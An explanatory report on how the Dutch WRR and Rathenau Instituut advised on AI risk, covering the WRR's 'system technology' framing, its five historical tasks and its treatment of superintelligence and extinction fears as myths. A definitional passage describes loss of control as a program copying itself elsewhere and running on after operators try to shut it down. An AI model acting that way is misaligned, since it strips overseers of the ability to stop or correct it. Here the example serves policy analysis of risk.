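# The Rathenau Instituut and the WRR on the risks of artificial intelligence

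## The two advisory bodies and what they are for

The Netherlands has two publicly funded bodies that advise on how society should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). One is the Wetenschappelijke Raad voor het Regeringsbeleid (WRR), the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, a small council of professors that looks at long-term policy. The other is the Rathenau Instituut, a research institute in The Hague that studies how science and technology affect society. In November 2021 the WRR published *Opgave AI* (*Mission AI*), which ranks AI with electricity and the steam engine. The Rathenau Instituut followed in December 2023 with a shorter study of generative AI, which produces text and images.

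Both bodies work by persuading ministers and members of parliament. They do not make rules or test AI models for the state. By 2018, these politicians were already hearing about biased algorithms and threats to jobs, and a few senators were raising the possibility that AI would destroy humanity.

### The WRR: a council for the long term

The government set up the WRR provisionally in 1972, and parliament made it permanent with the *Instellingswet W.R.R.* of 30 June 1976. The act requires the council to supply scientifically grounded information about developments that may affect society in the longer term, to warn in good time of contradictions and bottlenecks in policy, and to set out alternatives. The act mentions only the government as the recipient of this advice, but *Mission AI* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021), the English summary of the council's AI report, describes the council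 as an adviser to both government and parliament.

The Crown appoints the council's five to eleven members for five-year terms, on the nomination of the prime minister and with the agreement of the other ministers, so the cabinet in effect chooses its own advisers. The eight members in office when *Mission AI* came out all held university chairs, in fields ranging from law and monetary economics to neurology and water management. None was a professor of computer science, though the council brings in outside experts for its projects and sends every report to external reviewers.

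The WRR's office belongs administratively to the Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department, and is funded from that ministry's budget. According to the WRR's *Zelfstudie t.b.v. Evaluatiecommissie Subramaniam* (2022), a self-study for an outside evaluation committee, its director also sits on the ministry's management board. These are close ties for an independent adviser, and the main safeguard is the council's control over what it works on. With the *Wet van 11 december 1997 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R.* (Staatsblad, 1998), parliament exempted the WRR from the general law on advisory councils. The founding act in its present form also has an article, absent from the 1976 text, under which the council adopts its own work programme and only has to consult the prime minister first.

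The council uses this freedom. When the justice minister asked for advice on the future of policing, it declined to start a formal advisory project and wrote a background paper instead. When two ministers asked whether the country could go on paying for health care, it accepted the request but also asked whether there would be enough staff and public support. The WRR was never bound to the cabinet's phrasing, which matters when explaining what *Mission AI* covers.

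The law requires less of the cabinet's response to a report than custom does. The act obliges the prime minister to inform the council of the ministers' views on a report, but it sets no deadline and does not mention a letter to parliament. In practice, according to the WRR, the cabinet always responds to its advisory reports, but not necessarily to its shorter policy briefs and exploratory studies. An earlier evaluation committee suggested that the council might reply to a cabinet response when one called for it. The council decided against this because it thought replying would draw it too far into politics, so the written exchange normally ends with the cabinet's response.

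### The Rathenau Instituut: technology assessment

The Rathenau Instituut began in 1986 as NOTA, an office that the education ministry set up for technology assessment, the study of a technology's social effects to inform political decisions and public debate. It took its present name in 1994 in honour of the physicist Gerhart Rathenau, who had led a government committee on the social effects of microelectronics. The institute's work on the genetic editing of food crops is an example of its method. Its researchers asked Dutch citizens what they thought of the technique and found concerns beyond those a laboratory safety test could address. The citizens did not reject the technique, but they doubted that it was safe or necessary and did not trust large companies to use it for sustainable ends.

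The Rathenau Instituut is based on a founding decree, a lighter legal basis than the WRR's act of parliament. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science gives it a basic grant through the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. In 2023 this grant was €5.3 million out of a total income of €6.1 million, according to the institute's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023*. Most of the rest came from projects for ministries, the European Union and research funders. The institute wants such outside money to add no more than 20 per cent to the basic grant, and in 2023 it added 15 per cent. Before accepting a project it checks whether the work fits the tasks in the decree and whether it will be free to publish the results.

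The education minister appoints the institute's board members and, every five years, an outside committee to evaluate the institute. A programme council advises the board on its work programme. The council's membership is deliberately mixed, and in 2023 it included a member of the European Parliament, a newspaper commentator, a Shell employee and a director-general from the interior ministry.

Parliament uses the institute's work more regularly than anyone else. The institute's researchers send short "messages to parliament" ahead of debates, appear at committee hearings and answer questions from individual members. On 26 March 2018, for example, van Est, Hamer and Kool told the committee for justice and security how AI in government bears on human rights, and how people could keep meaningful control over it (*Bijdrage Rathenau Instituut aan het rondetafelgesprek Artificiële intelligentie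 in het recht*, 2018). Hamer and Kool later co-wrote the study of generative AI. In 2023 the papers of the two chambers mentioned the institute 497 times, which shows its visibility but is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

### What follows from the difference

A WRR report usually argues for a particular policy direction. The council spends about two years on an average project, tries to reach consensus among its members, and ends with recommendations, to which the cabinet replies. Rathenau reports more often survey an issue and the options for dealing with it. The institute's study of generative AI is one of the Rathenau Scans, a series of short projects in which researchers describe a new technology, discuss the public values at stake and lay out the policy options. "Public values" is the Dutch policy term for what the state ought to protect, such as privacy, equality, autonomy,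 safety and the rule of law. The 2023 evaluation committee thought the institute too modest in this role and urged it to take positions more openly in public debate.

One would therefore expect the WRR to work slowly and reach firm conclusions, and the Rathenau Instituut to work quickly and draw cautious ones. The timing of their publications bears out the difference in speed. The WRR took almost three and a half years to complete *Mission AI*, finishing a year before the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI famous. The Rathenau Instituut completed its scan about a year after that release.

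The division between advising the government and advising parliament is not strict, however. Both AI studies began with a request from the executive. The cabinet asked for *Mission AI*, and the Ministry of the Interior asked for the scan. Frans Brom, the WRR's director during the AI project, had also worked at the Rathenau Instituut, as head of technology assessment from 2007 to 2015.

### The request of June 2018

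Work by the Rathenau Instituut helped lead to *Mission AI*. The Senate had asked the cabinet to find out whether society was paying enough attention to the ethics of digitalisation. *Doelgericht digitaliseren* (2018), a Rathenau Instituut report, recounts that the institute took up the question and in February 2017 published *Opwaarderen*, which found privacy, safety, equal treatment and autonomy under pressure. The cabinet replied to that report, and to a second one on human rights and robots, in the interior ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2018), dated 9 March. The trade publication Computable reported that the cabinet's plans included research into the impact of AI on public values.

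Three months later the cabinet asked the WRR for advice on the same subject. The economics minister, Stef Blok, later told parliament that the state secretary for economic affairs had submitted the request on the cabinet's behalf on 11 June 2018 (Blok (2021), *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). By the WRR's count, more than ten members of the government signed it. An interview with the WRR's chair, Corien Prins, on the medical site Oncologie.nu puts the number at thirteen ministers and state secretaries from nine ministries. Of the other two formal requests the council worked on in those years, one came from a single minister and the other from two.

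According to the WRR's project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, the government wanted an overarching study across disciplines to supplement the growing number of existing studies of AI. The WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018), a report of the meeting that began the project, gives the fullest account of what the cabinet had in mind. The cabinet hoped AI could help predict crime and health risks, detect unwanted content on social media and prevent school dropout. Its concerns were discrimination, undesirable steering of citizens' behaviour, and how far people can check and correct AI systems. It also mentioned jobs and productivity.

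This wording favoured a study of how AI affects each of the things a decent society protects once schools, police forces and hospitals start using it. That approach suits observable harms and gives every ministry a share in the answer, but it leaves out the worst that could happen and how likely that is. One could stretch the wording to cover those questions, since safety is a public value and a powerful enough system that nobody can correct might threaten far more than one citizen's benefit claim. But a list of public values presupposes a working society in which to defend them, and the cabinet's examples all concern harms within such a society.

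Senators had already raised the larger worry with ministers. On 17 April 2018, eight weeks before the request to the WRR, Socialist Party senators asked the government about Stephen Hawking's call to set limits on AI in advance so that it would not destroy humanity. They added that systems cleverer than people would not simply let themselves be stopped unless someone had built in safety valves. The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2018), the Senate's record of the exchange, includes the reply from the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, dated two weeks after the request. She wrote to the Socialist senators about safety, privacy and autonomy, called the existing legal framework solid enough for the time being, and promised a broader debate that could, if necessary, cover the subjects they had raised. She neither shared nor rejected the fear of extinction in that part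 of her letter.

The subject came up once more at the WRR's opening meeting on 2 October 2018. More than seventy people took part, and the prime minister attended the first part. Catelijne Muller, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, listed the areas where AI would have an impact and included superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) between ethics and legislation. The WRR's account of the discussion afterwards covers robot judges, school places, automated weapons and staff training, but does not mention superintelligence again. The narrow wording of the request may have contributed to this, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the council freely rewrites the questions it is given.

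### Five terms

The Dutch debate mixes dangers of very different size, so this report distinguishes three kinds. *Present-day harm* is damage that AI systems already do or plainly could do now. At the WRR's meeting, Muller gave the example of a system that American courts had used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, which turned out to be biased against black defendants. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of damage on the scale of a whole society or larger, for instance if terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed millions. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

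*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct it, as when a program copies itself to other computers and keeps running after its operators have tried to switch it off. The term describes how things go wrong, and the damage can be small or total. *Generative AI* refers to systems that produce new text, images, sound or computer code on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example. These systems can already cause harm, for example by inventing a false accusation against a real person, and some experts also see them as a step towards the larger dangers.

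### The main documents by date

- 11 June 2018: the cabinet asks the WRR for advice on AI and public values.
- 5 November 2021: the WRR offers *Opgave AI*, its report no. 105, to Prime Minister Mark Rutte; the covering letter is WRR (2021).
- 7 October 2022: six members of the government sign the response, the cabinet's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022).
- January 2023: *Mission AI* appears as a book in English.
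- 6 December 2023: the Rathenau Instituut publishes its scan of generative AI, with an English edition in March 2024.
- January 2024: the government presents its own vision on generative AI.

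## Why the WRR calls AI a system technology

In 2018 the cabinet asked how AI would affect public values. The WRR first asked what type of technology AI is. Prins and colleagues reasoned that the answer would let them learn from how earlier societies had dealt with similar technologies, and look past the controversies of the moment. They chose the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer as comparisons, and organised the rest of *Mission AI* around five tasks drawn from the history of those four technologies.

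The first three chapters of the Dutch edition set out the argument, which runs in seven steps:

1. AI systems analyse their surroundings and act with some autonomy, so the term covers a wide range of applications.
2. Since about 2010 these applications have been moving out of the laboratory and into ordinary use.
3. AI has the three marks by which economists recognise a general-purpose technology.
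4. Technologies of that kind change society as a whole, over decades and in ways that people largely fail to foresee.
5. Because they can touch every public value, nobody can list in advance which values AI will affect, or how.
6. The earlier cases do show recurring tasks that a society faces when it takes such a technology into use. The council counts five.
7. Government should therefore build a lasting capacity to carry out those tasks, instead of working through a fixed list of risks.

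### From the laboratory into daily life

The council began by rejecting two definitions of AI. Under one, AI is any use of algorithms, which would include a pocket calculator. Under the other, it is only machines that fully replicate human intelligence, which nobody had built. Definitions in between tend to go out of date, because people stop calling something AI once they understand how to do it.

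The WRR chose the definition used by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. *A Definition of AI* (2018) was meant to give the group a common definition for its own publications. In the version that Prins and colleagues quote, a system counts as AI if it behaves intelligently, which means that it examines its surroundings and acts, with "some degree of autonomy", to pursue particular goals. They thought this definition was broad enough to outlast changes in what people call AI. Its mention of autonomy also suited deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

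The definition sets no minimum for autonomy, so a spam filter and a self-driving car both meet it. This breadth supports the council's case that AI is everywhere, but it also means that the term covers systems that differ greatly in how much harm they can do.

AI has existed as a research field since a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956, and the council dates its broad move into society to the years after 2010. Scientific publications on AI grew by 8 per cent a year between 1996 and 2001, 18 per cent between 2002 and 2007, and 23 per cent after 2015. By 2018 AI accounted for 2 to 3 per cent of all scientific articles worldwide, almost three times its share in the late 1990s. Growth in patents picked up later, from an average of 8 per cent a year in 2006–2011 to 28 per cent in 2012–2017. Half of all the AI inventions that had ever been patented dated from 2013 to 2018.

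These figures measure what laboratories and companies produced. A company can patent an invention that nobody uses, so the figures are only indirect evidence that AI had entered society. Private investment in AI start-ups, which Stanford researchers put at $1.3 billion in 2010 and $40 billion in 2018, is also indirect evidence, since investors were betting on future use. The council's examples of AI already in use are more convincing. The Dutch police used a system that predicts where and when robberies are likely, and almost all of the country's 168 police districts had a version of it. In 2019, 74 Dutch public-service projects used AI. By the time of the report, the courts had also ruled against one government system, SyRI, which searched for benefit fraud.

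### The three marks of a general-purpose technology

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the name "general-purpose technology" to inventions that serve many different ends, unlike a lawnmower or a microscope. Such a technology spreads to many sectors, products and production processes, and it keeps improving, becoming cheaper and more efficient. It also prompts complementary innovations, which raise productivity across the economy. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only after factory owners had reorganised their buildings and work around it.

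The WRR found the first mark easy to establish for AI, with examples from farming, manufacturing, banking, medicine and entertainment. For the second, it cited past scientific advances and Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. The third was harder to establish. The council conceded that AI was too young for anyone to demonstrate complementary innovations conclusively, and it relied on forecasts by Accenture, PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte. PwC, for example, had predicted in 2017 that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. These firms earn money by advising clients on new technology, and they were predicting productivity gains rather than observing them.

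The council had a historical reason to expect the gains to come late. Electricity took years to yield a net benefit for the economy, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But this defence makes the third mark hard to test, because if rising productivity confirms that AI is a general-purpose technology, and flat productivity shows only that the gains have yet to come, no early evidence could count against the claim.

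Seven months before the WRR published its report, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, called it premature to equate AI with a general-purpose technology. In their view, people had been quick to apply the label because AI has many uses and because they expect so much of a machine that can do tasks associated with natural intelligence. In their subtitle, they instead use "large technical system", a term historians of technology use for networks such as the electricity grid. The two economists were not writing about the WRR, but their objection is relevant to its argument, because the council's historical comparison depends on AI meeting economists' criteria for a general-purpose technology.

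### Why the council wanted its own term

The WRR concluded that AI is a general-purpose technology but chose to call it a system technology instead. Most of the literature on general-purpose technologies tries to measure their effects on economic growth. This requires very complex models, from which it is difficult to draw strong conclusions, according to Prins and colleagues. The council was more interested in how a technology changes the way people live and work. It also wanted to avoid the dispute over how many general-purpose technologies there have been. Some scholars recognise only a handful, others go back to the domestication of livestock and the forging of bronze, and one author found twenty-eight in the literature.

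The council objected mainly to the emphasis of the term "general-purpose technology", which describes how versatile a technology is. It wanted a term that described a technology's effects on society, and it used "system" in two senses. First, AI is part of a larger technical system of data and hardware, much as electricity needs generators, cables and batteries. Second, AI affects systems and processes throughout society, which have to adapt to it through a long period of trial and negotiation. The publisher's abstract for the English edition by Prins and colleagues describes system technologies as rare.

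The term "system technology" changes the emphasis but not the criteria. The council defines it by the same three characteristics the economists use and offers no separate measure of systemic effect on society. One would expect a concept built around social effects to include the printing press, which the council describes as having radically changed society despite its limited range of uses. Yet the printing press is not among the council's examples of system technologies.

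The term still has a practical advantage. A minister who hears that AI is a general-purpose technology may conclude that it is a matter for the economics ministry. Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Opgave AI* that neither a group of experts nor the staff of one or a few ministries can guide a system technology. This argument was useful for a cabinet in which nine ministries had signed the request for advice.

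### How the motor car yields the five tasks

The council arranges its history by task and draws examples from different technologies, rather than following one technology from beginning to end. The combustion engine, and the motor car in particular, comes up under all five tasks, so readers can put those examples together and see how much of the argument one case supports.

People first saw the car as a carriage without a horse. Some used it for sport or for their health, believing that the "thin air" they breathed at speed was good for the lungs. Many expected it to reduce pollution in cities, and it did remove horse dung from the streets, but few realised that cars would cause pollution of their own. Manufacturers raced their vehicles in public, which made people familiar with cars but also inflated expectations of what they could do. The council draws its first task, *demystification*,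 from episodes like these. It means that a society has to replace unrealistic hopes and fears with a sound idea of what the technology is and can do.

A car was also of little use without steel, paved roads, petrol stations and repair shops. Early in the twentieth century many people doubted that the car would ever be practical, because a horse was manoeuvrable and could manage on the ground as it was. Henry Ford's success owed much to a large network of dealers and of outlets for tyres, batteries and spare parts, and the American government helped by passing road-building laws in 1916 and 1921. The council calls the second task *contextualisation*, which means adapting the technical and social surroundings until the technology works in practice. One part of this is rebuilding an environment to suit a machine, which the council calls "enveloping", a word it borrows from the philosopher Luciano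 Floridi. A modern street, with its tarmac, parking spaces and traffic signs, is an envelope for cars, and pedestrians have learned to keep to the pavement.

The first fatal car accidents set off protests and a "battle for the street", in which drivers gradually pushed market traders, horse riders and pedestrians off the road. People on low incomes lost the most space. In the 1930s the car lobby persuaded the public that roads were meant mainly for motor vehicles, schools taught children to look out for traffic, and crossing a junction diagonally became an offence. Citizens later won back some of the space. The council credits an activist Dutch engineer with inventing the speed hump in 1970, and a few years later the government approved the *woonerf*, a residential zone where pedestrians have priority. The third task, *engagement*, follows from this struggle. Companies and governments are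 usually the first to use a new technology, which strengthens those who already have power, so other groups need a say in how it develops.

*Regulation*, the fourth task, took the longest. In the second half of the nineteenth century, Britain's Red Flag Acts required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every mechanical vehicle on a public road, which made the vehicles safer but nearly useless. The Netherlands introduced its first urban speed limit only in 1957. It added a motorway speed limit in 1974, compulsory seat belts for drivers and front-seat passengers in 1975, regular roadworthiness tests in 1982, and compulsory seat belts for other passengers in 1992. The WRR uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why the rules came so slowly. Early on, a government knows too little about a technology to regulate it well. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology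 and powerful companies have formed around it, so it is hard to change. The WRR adds that good rules need not hold a technology back, since driving would be more dangerous and probably less popular without tests, insurance and traffic laws.

The last task is *positioning*, which concerns a country's place in the world. Swiss, Belgian, German and American inventors all contributed to the combustion engine, which played a vital part in both world wars. In the 1920s the United States and Canada built nearly 90 per cent of the world's trucks, cars and tractors, and other countries adopted policies to cope with American dominance. The council concludes from this and similar cases that no country has managed to keep a system technology to itself, and that trying tends to backfire.

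Of the five tasks, contextualisation, engagement and regulation follow quite naturally from the history of the car. Positioning is less well supported, because the council also reports that Detroit dominated the industry for many years, in America and beyond. The council's best figures for the claim that national control backfires concern satellite components rather than cars. The American share of that market fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999, after politicians restricted exports out of fear of Chinese espionage. But the council dates the strict export act to 1999, so the act cannot have caused most of the fall.

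The task of demystification fits worst. According to the council, people swing between excessive hope and excessive fear, and both distract from the right questions. With the car, people's serious mistake was to underestimate the danger. The council has to take its examples of exaggerated fear from other technologies, above all electricity. Critics thought that street lighting violated the separation of light and darkness in Genesis, and Thomas Edison killed a dog with his rival's alternating current to frighten the public. But some fears about electricity were correct. In October 1889 a worker, John Feeks, died on the electric cables above a New York street, where his body hung smoking for 45 minutes. The uproar led to a major inquiry into the power companies and more control for city governments. The council's history gives no rule for telling the correct fears from the silly ones beforehand.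 The same weakness affects how the council applies the task to AI, where it classed several fears about the future as myths.

### Why the WRR would not list the values at stake

The cabinet's request was about public values, but the WRR argued that no list of values at stake, such as privacy, equality and safety, could be reliable over the long term. A technology that people can use for almost anything can affect almost any value, and it often has effects that nobody intended. Edison designed the gramophone as an office machine for dictation. The water pipes that engineers laid to prevent disease also relieved women of the heavy work of fetching water. Electric light reduced deaths from house fires, many of which had started with oil lamps. Cars helped shape the youth culture of the 1960s.

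Prins and colleagues expect AI to affect safety and health, autonomy and freedom, civil rights and the rule of law, and justice and inclusion, but say that most of the ways it will do so cannot yet be foreseen. They infer that government should prepare for the recurring tasks rather than for particular effects. In their covering letter to the prime minister, they apply the same reasoning to the cabinet's question of whether its existing policy instruments were adequate for AI. They answer that the government needs a more solid policy infrastructure, rooted in politics as well as the civil service, which is why they propose an AI coordination centre.

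The inference is a good argument against a closed list of dangers. An official in 1900 who listed the dangers of the motor car would have missed most of its effects on cities and daily life. But he would probably have included collisions, a danger that the legislators behind the Red Flag Acts had seen decades earlier. People can foresee some of a technology's effects even if they cannot foresee them all, so a government can keep an open list, put the gravest dangers at the top and revise it as it learns. The council partly accepts this. It calls attempts to identify the affected values and rights an important basis for targeted action on current problems, and presents its own approach as an addition for the longer term.

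A permanent policy organisation would need such a list anyway, because its staff have to decide what to look for first. The five tasks offer little help with that decision. They prompt a government to ask who should be involved and what rules it needs, but they don't include estimating how bad an outcome could be or how likely it is. A government would apply the same five tasks to a biased recruitment program and to a failure that paralysed the country. The cabinet's request had already omitted the worst possible outcomes, and the council's method did not add them.

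### Hindsight and the choice of precedents

All four of the council's precedents succeeded, but in 2021 nobody could be sure that AI would too. The comparison also leaves out inventions that once raised similar hopes and came to little. The WRR anticipates part of this objection by denying that history always repeats itself or that technology follows a fixed course, and by describing its findings as general patterns. It can also reply that it did not pick the four to suit its argument, since scholars most often cite the same four as general-purpose technologies, with information technology in place of the computer.

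A mistake of this kind would have done the Netherlands little harm. If AI had turned out to be an ordinary technology, the country would have had a coordination centre it did not need. The council's choice of technologies for comparison is a greater problem. Jade Leung, whose Oxford thesis the council uses, grouped AI with aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography as general-purpose technologies in which states have a strategic interest. The WRR also discusses these fields, along with nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but they are not in the main group from which it says it draws its lessons.

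The WRR draws its lessons from technologies such as the steam engine and the car, which gave governments little reason to consider holding a technology back. It mentions two cases that did, but uses them to make other points. After scientists learned to clone genes in 1973, researchers at the Asilomar conference agreed to a voluntary moratorium on genetic modification so that the medical authorities could work out safety guidelines. The council cites this as an example of experts taking part in public debate. It cites the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, as proof that international rules can work. If the council had put such cases at the centre, it might have added a task such as "deciding what nobody should build yet" to its other five.

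There is a good argument for the council's choice. AI is more like electricity than nuclear weapons in that schools, hospitals and tax offices all use it. Most of the rules a country needs for AI will therefore differ by application, as rules for electrical appliances do. The comparison works well for present-day harm but less well for catastrophic risk, which depends on what a few very capable systems might do and little on how many offices use AI.

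The council also gives many examples but little evidence that the five tasks matter. A good test of whether a society does better when it takes a task seriously would compare societies that did so with societies that did not. The report's closest comparison comes from Calestous Juma, a scholar of resistance to innovation. Mobile phones and genetically modified crops arrived at about the same time. People all over the world accepted the phone with little resistance, while Europeans rejected the crops that Americans embraced. This supports the view that public perception can decide whether a technology succeeds. It does not show that the Europeans were wrong, and the council does not claim they were.

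### Decades of change and the speed of AI

On their page introducing the English edition, Prins and colleagues expect the transition to take place "during the coming decades". The WRR grants that technologies spread around the world more quickly than they used to, but argues that making them work and getting people to trust them depends on social processes that are not necessarily any faster. In one of its recent examples, shops began to scan barcodes in the mid-1970s, but organizations along the whole production chain needed another thirty years to make the changes required for general use. In another, online shopping took more than two decades to take off after Amazon's founding in 1994, because it depended on secure payment systems and regional distribution centres.

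ChatGPT came out a year after the report and spread faster than these examples would have suggested. While the first motorists had to wait for roads, the first ChatGPT users already had the browsers, phones and internet connections they needed, partly because earlier digital technologies had taken decades to become established. Since 2023, developers have released more capable models every few months, and anyone with an internet connection can start using one the day it is released.

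The council's claim concerns how long institutions take to adapt, so this does not refute it. A hospital that wants to rely on AI for diagnosis still has to train its staff, check its data and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Generative AI also fits the council's description of such processes rather well. The council wrote that they move in fits and starts, and that a technology can seem stuck for years until the supporting inventions are in place and its use suddenly picks up.

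Some dangers of AI can arise before institutions have adapted. A criminal who uses an AI model to break into a computer network needs only the model, so the timing of such harms depends on how fast models improve and spread. The council's account of regulation assumes a slower process, in which governments begin with flexible instruments, learn from experience and gradually move to binding rules. Dutch road safety developed this way over 35 years, from the first urban speed limit to rear seat belts. A government that followed the same course with AI would be writing rules for models that their makers had replaced several times over. The council itself warned against extrapolating from the past, and that warning also applies to its own estimate of decades.

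### A technology that acts

The council acknowledged several differences between AI and its predecessors. Like electricity, AI is partly intangible and exists only as part of a product or service, and scientists worked on it long before anyone saw how to make money from it. Citizens are better organised than they were in the age of steam and less willing to bear the costs of change. But AI emerged when many people opposed strong government guidance of the economy. These differences affect how a country carries out the five tasks, but are no reason to doubt the tasks themselves.

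Autonomy might be such a reason, and the council included it in its definition of AI. It explains autonomy with an idea from Floridi. When a driver presses the brake pedal, one technology, the brake, acts on another, the wheel, but a person starts the process. In a self-driving car, the control system applies the brake with no person involved at that moment. Traffic fines often work this way already. A camera photographs a speeding car, and the registered keeper receives a penalty notice that no official needed to write. The WRR sees this autonomy as one of three new features of AI. The others are that makers keep updating their products after selling them, and that much of the hardware and software is hidden from the people who depend on it.

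Updates somewhat weaken the comparison with cars. A roadworthiness test makes sense because a car changes slowly, mostly through wear, while an AI product that passes an inspection in January may behave differently by June after an update. Autonomy weakens the comparison further. The council writes that autonomy raises questions of human control, responsibility and legal liability, but it does not ask whether this calls for a sixth task. It deals with control under the existing tasks, for example by asking for clear legal rules and better training for people who work with AI systems.

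Treating AI as a system technology is a reasonable way to handle a system for traffic fines or benefit claims, where an official can overrule the outcome and a judge can forbid the whole practice, as happened with SyRI. It is less useful for a system that its operators cannot stop. Steam engines, power lines and cars killed many people, and companies fought hard against safety rules, but people could shut down a particular machine by closing a valve or cutting the current. The history of these technologies therefore contains almost nothing about loss of control, so the WRR had to look elsewhere for arguments when it judged that danger.

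## What the WRR said about superintelligence and human extinction

The council found those arguments in books by AI researchers and their critics and set them out in chapter 4 of the Dutch report, which deals with demystification, the first of the five tasks. Two of the ideas that Prins and colleagues want to counter there are that AI will soon equal human beings and that a malicious AI could turn against them. The council calls both myths, but in explaining why, it concedes a good deal to the people who worry about extinction.

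### The eight myths

According to the council, a technology with so many uses is hard to picture, so people think in extremes. Jeff Bezos of Amazon announced a golden age of AI, while Elon Musk warned that "we are summoning the demon". Public demonstrations add to the confusion. In 2020 *The Guardian* printed an essay on why people need not fear robots, generated by GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Many readers were impressed, but editors had pieced the essay together from the best parts of eight attempts. Loaded terms such as "killer robot", and even the word "intelligence", also shape what people expect.

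The fear of extinction first appears in this part of the chapter, in a paragraph that also covers mass unemployment, a Big Brother state, theories about 5G radiation, and a rumour that Covid vaccines would connect people to an AI system. Worry about control was evidently not confined to conspiracy theorists, since a Dutch survey that the council cites a few lines later found that highly educated people worried mainly about privacy and a lack of control over AI systems.

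The chapter then takes up the myths one by one. Three concern the way AI works:

- *AI is neutral.* The council replies that biased data and the choices of designers carry over into the results.
- *AI has a superhuman rationality.* Many systems find correlations rather than causes, and some, such as programs that claim to read emotions from faces, have no scientific basis.
- *AI is a black box.* People use this term for four different problems. One of them is that companies keep their systems secret, which a government can change.

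Two concern its consequences:

- *AI will soon equal human beings.*
- *Malicious AI can turn against humanity.*

The last three are about digital technology in general:

- *Governments should regulate technology as little as possible.*
- *There is no alternative to the form technology has now.*
- *Technology can solve every social problem.*

The chapter's closing pages give the total as seven, although the three groups add up to eight. A more serious problem is that the council uses the word "myth" for both false descriptions and doubtful forecasts. Researchers can check whether an existing system is neutral, and they have often found that it isn't, but nobody in 2021 could check what AI would be able to do in 2040. The council admits that there is no such thing as "the real picture" of AI, because reality is too complex and uncertain.

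### "AI will soon equal human beings"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. Prins and colleagues trace the expectation of such AI to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote of a future "intelligence explosion", and to the writer Vernor Vinge, who thought clever machines would one day be to people what people are to animals. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected AGI in 2029. Several companies, including Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had made building it their stated mission.

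The council's doubts begin with AI's best-known demonstrations. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but almost 95 per cent of the answers are titles of Wikipedia pages, so the win showed skill at searching an encyclopedia rather than a command of language. An American cancer centre tried Watson in medicine, but some of Watson's advice was unsafe, and the centre ended the collaboration in 2017. Otto, a division of Uber, demonstrated a self-driving vehicle under tightly controlled conditions, but self-driving cars were involved in fatal accidents in everyday traffic. AlphaGo's win over a Go champion was impressive, but the program could do little besides solve problems of that type.

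Even real successes of this kind need not lead to general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls it a fallacy to place narrow and general intelligence on one scale and treat each success as a step towards general intelligence. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of deep learning, describe a gap between what people expect of AI and what it can do. They argue that people credit machines with the understanding a human would need for the same task. People also mistake progress on easy problems for progress on hard ones, and assume that a system that can drive on a motorway will soon be able to drive in a city centre. The council borrows their image that nobody gets nearer to the moon by climbing ever taller trees.

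An earlier passage, on the future of the laboratory, lists what the methods of 2021 lacked. A small child can recognise apples after seeing a few, but a program needed thousands of pictures. Programs failed at questions that people answer at once, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son. Images of traffic signs too small for the human eye could fool a self-driving car's software. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio said that neural networks learned surface regularities but no higher concepts. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis both said that general AI was not yet close to working.

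The council concluded that human-level AI was still far out of reach with current methods and would take fundamental breakthroughs. It thought AI was much more likely to overtake people in one narrow field after another in the coming years. It gave no date or probability, and it cited no survey of researchers' forecasts in this passage. It relied heavily on two sceptical books, one by Marcus and Davis and one by the data journalist Meredith Broussard.

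The council was less sceptical, however, than the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of superhuman AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. It sided with Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, who replied that nobody was settling Mars, whereas companies were investing heavily in AGI. Russell compared Ng to someone who builds a train that heads for a cliff and tells the passengers not to worry because the fuel will run out first. The council therefore wrote that society should take the goal of equalling human intelligence seriously.

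### "Malicious AI can turn against humanity"

The council calls this perhaps society's greatest fear about AI. It first traces the fear to Greek myths about artificial life, *Frankenstein*, decades of films, and the "uncanny valley", the revulsion people feel at a machine that looks almost but not quite human. This history may explain why the fear is so widespread, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, since people also told stories for thousands of years about plagues, which were real.

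Prins and colleagues' main objection is that the myth gives AI human traits, such as a lust for power, jealousy and a fear of death, without any reason to think that a machine would develop them. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker at length. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to an end, and that the end has to come from elsewhere, so a very intelligent machine need not want to rule anybody. He compares the fear that it would to a fear that aeroplanes, having outflown eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off our cattle. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, remarked that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone rather than intelligence.

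The WRR also objects that a malicious AI of this kind would require AGI, which was not in sight. And because the image is so powerful, it draws attention to something speculative and away from more serious threats that already exist.

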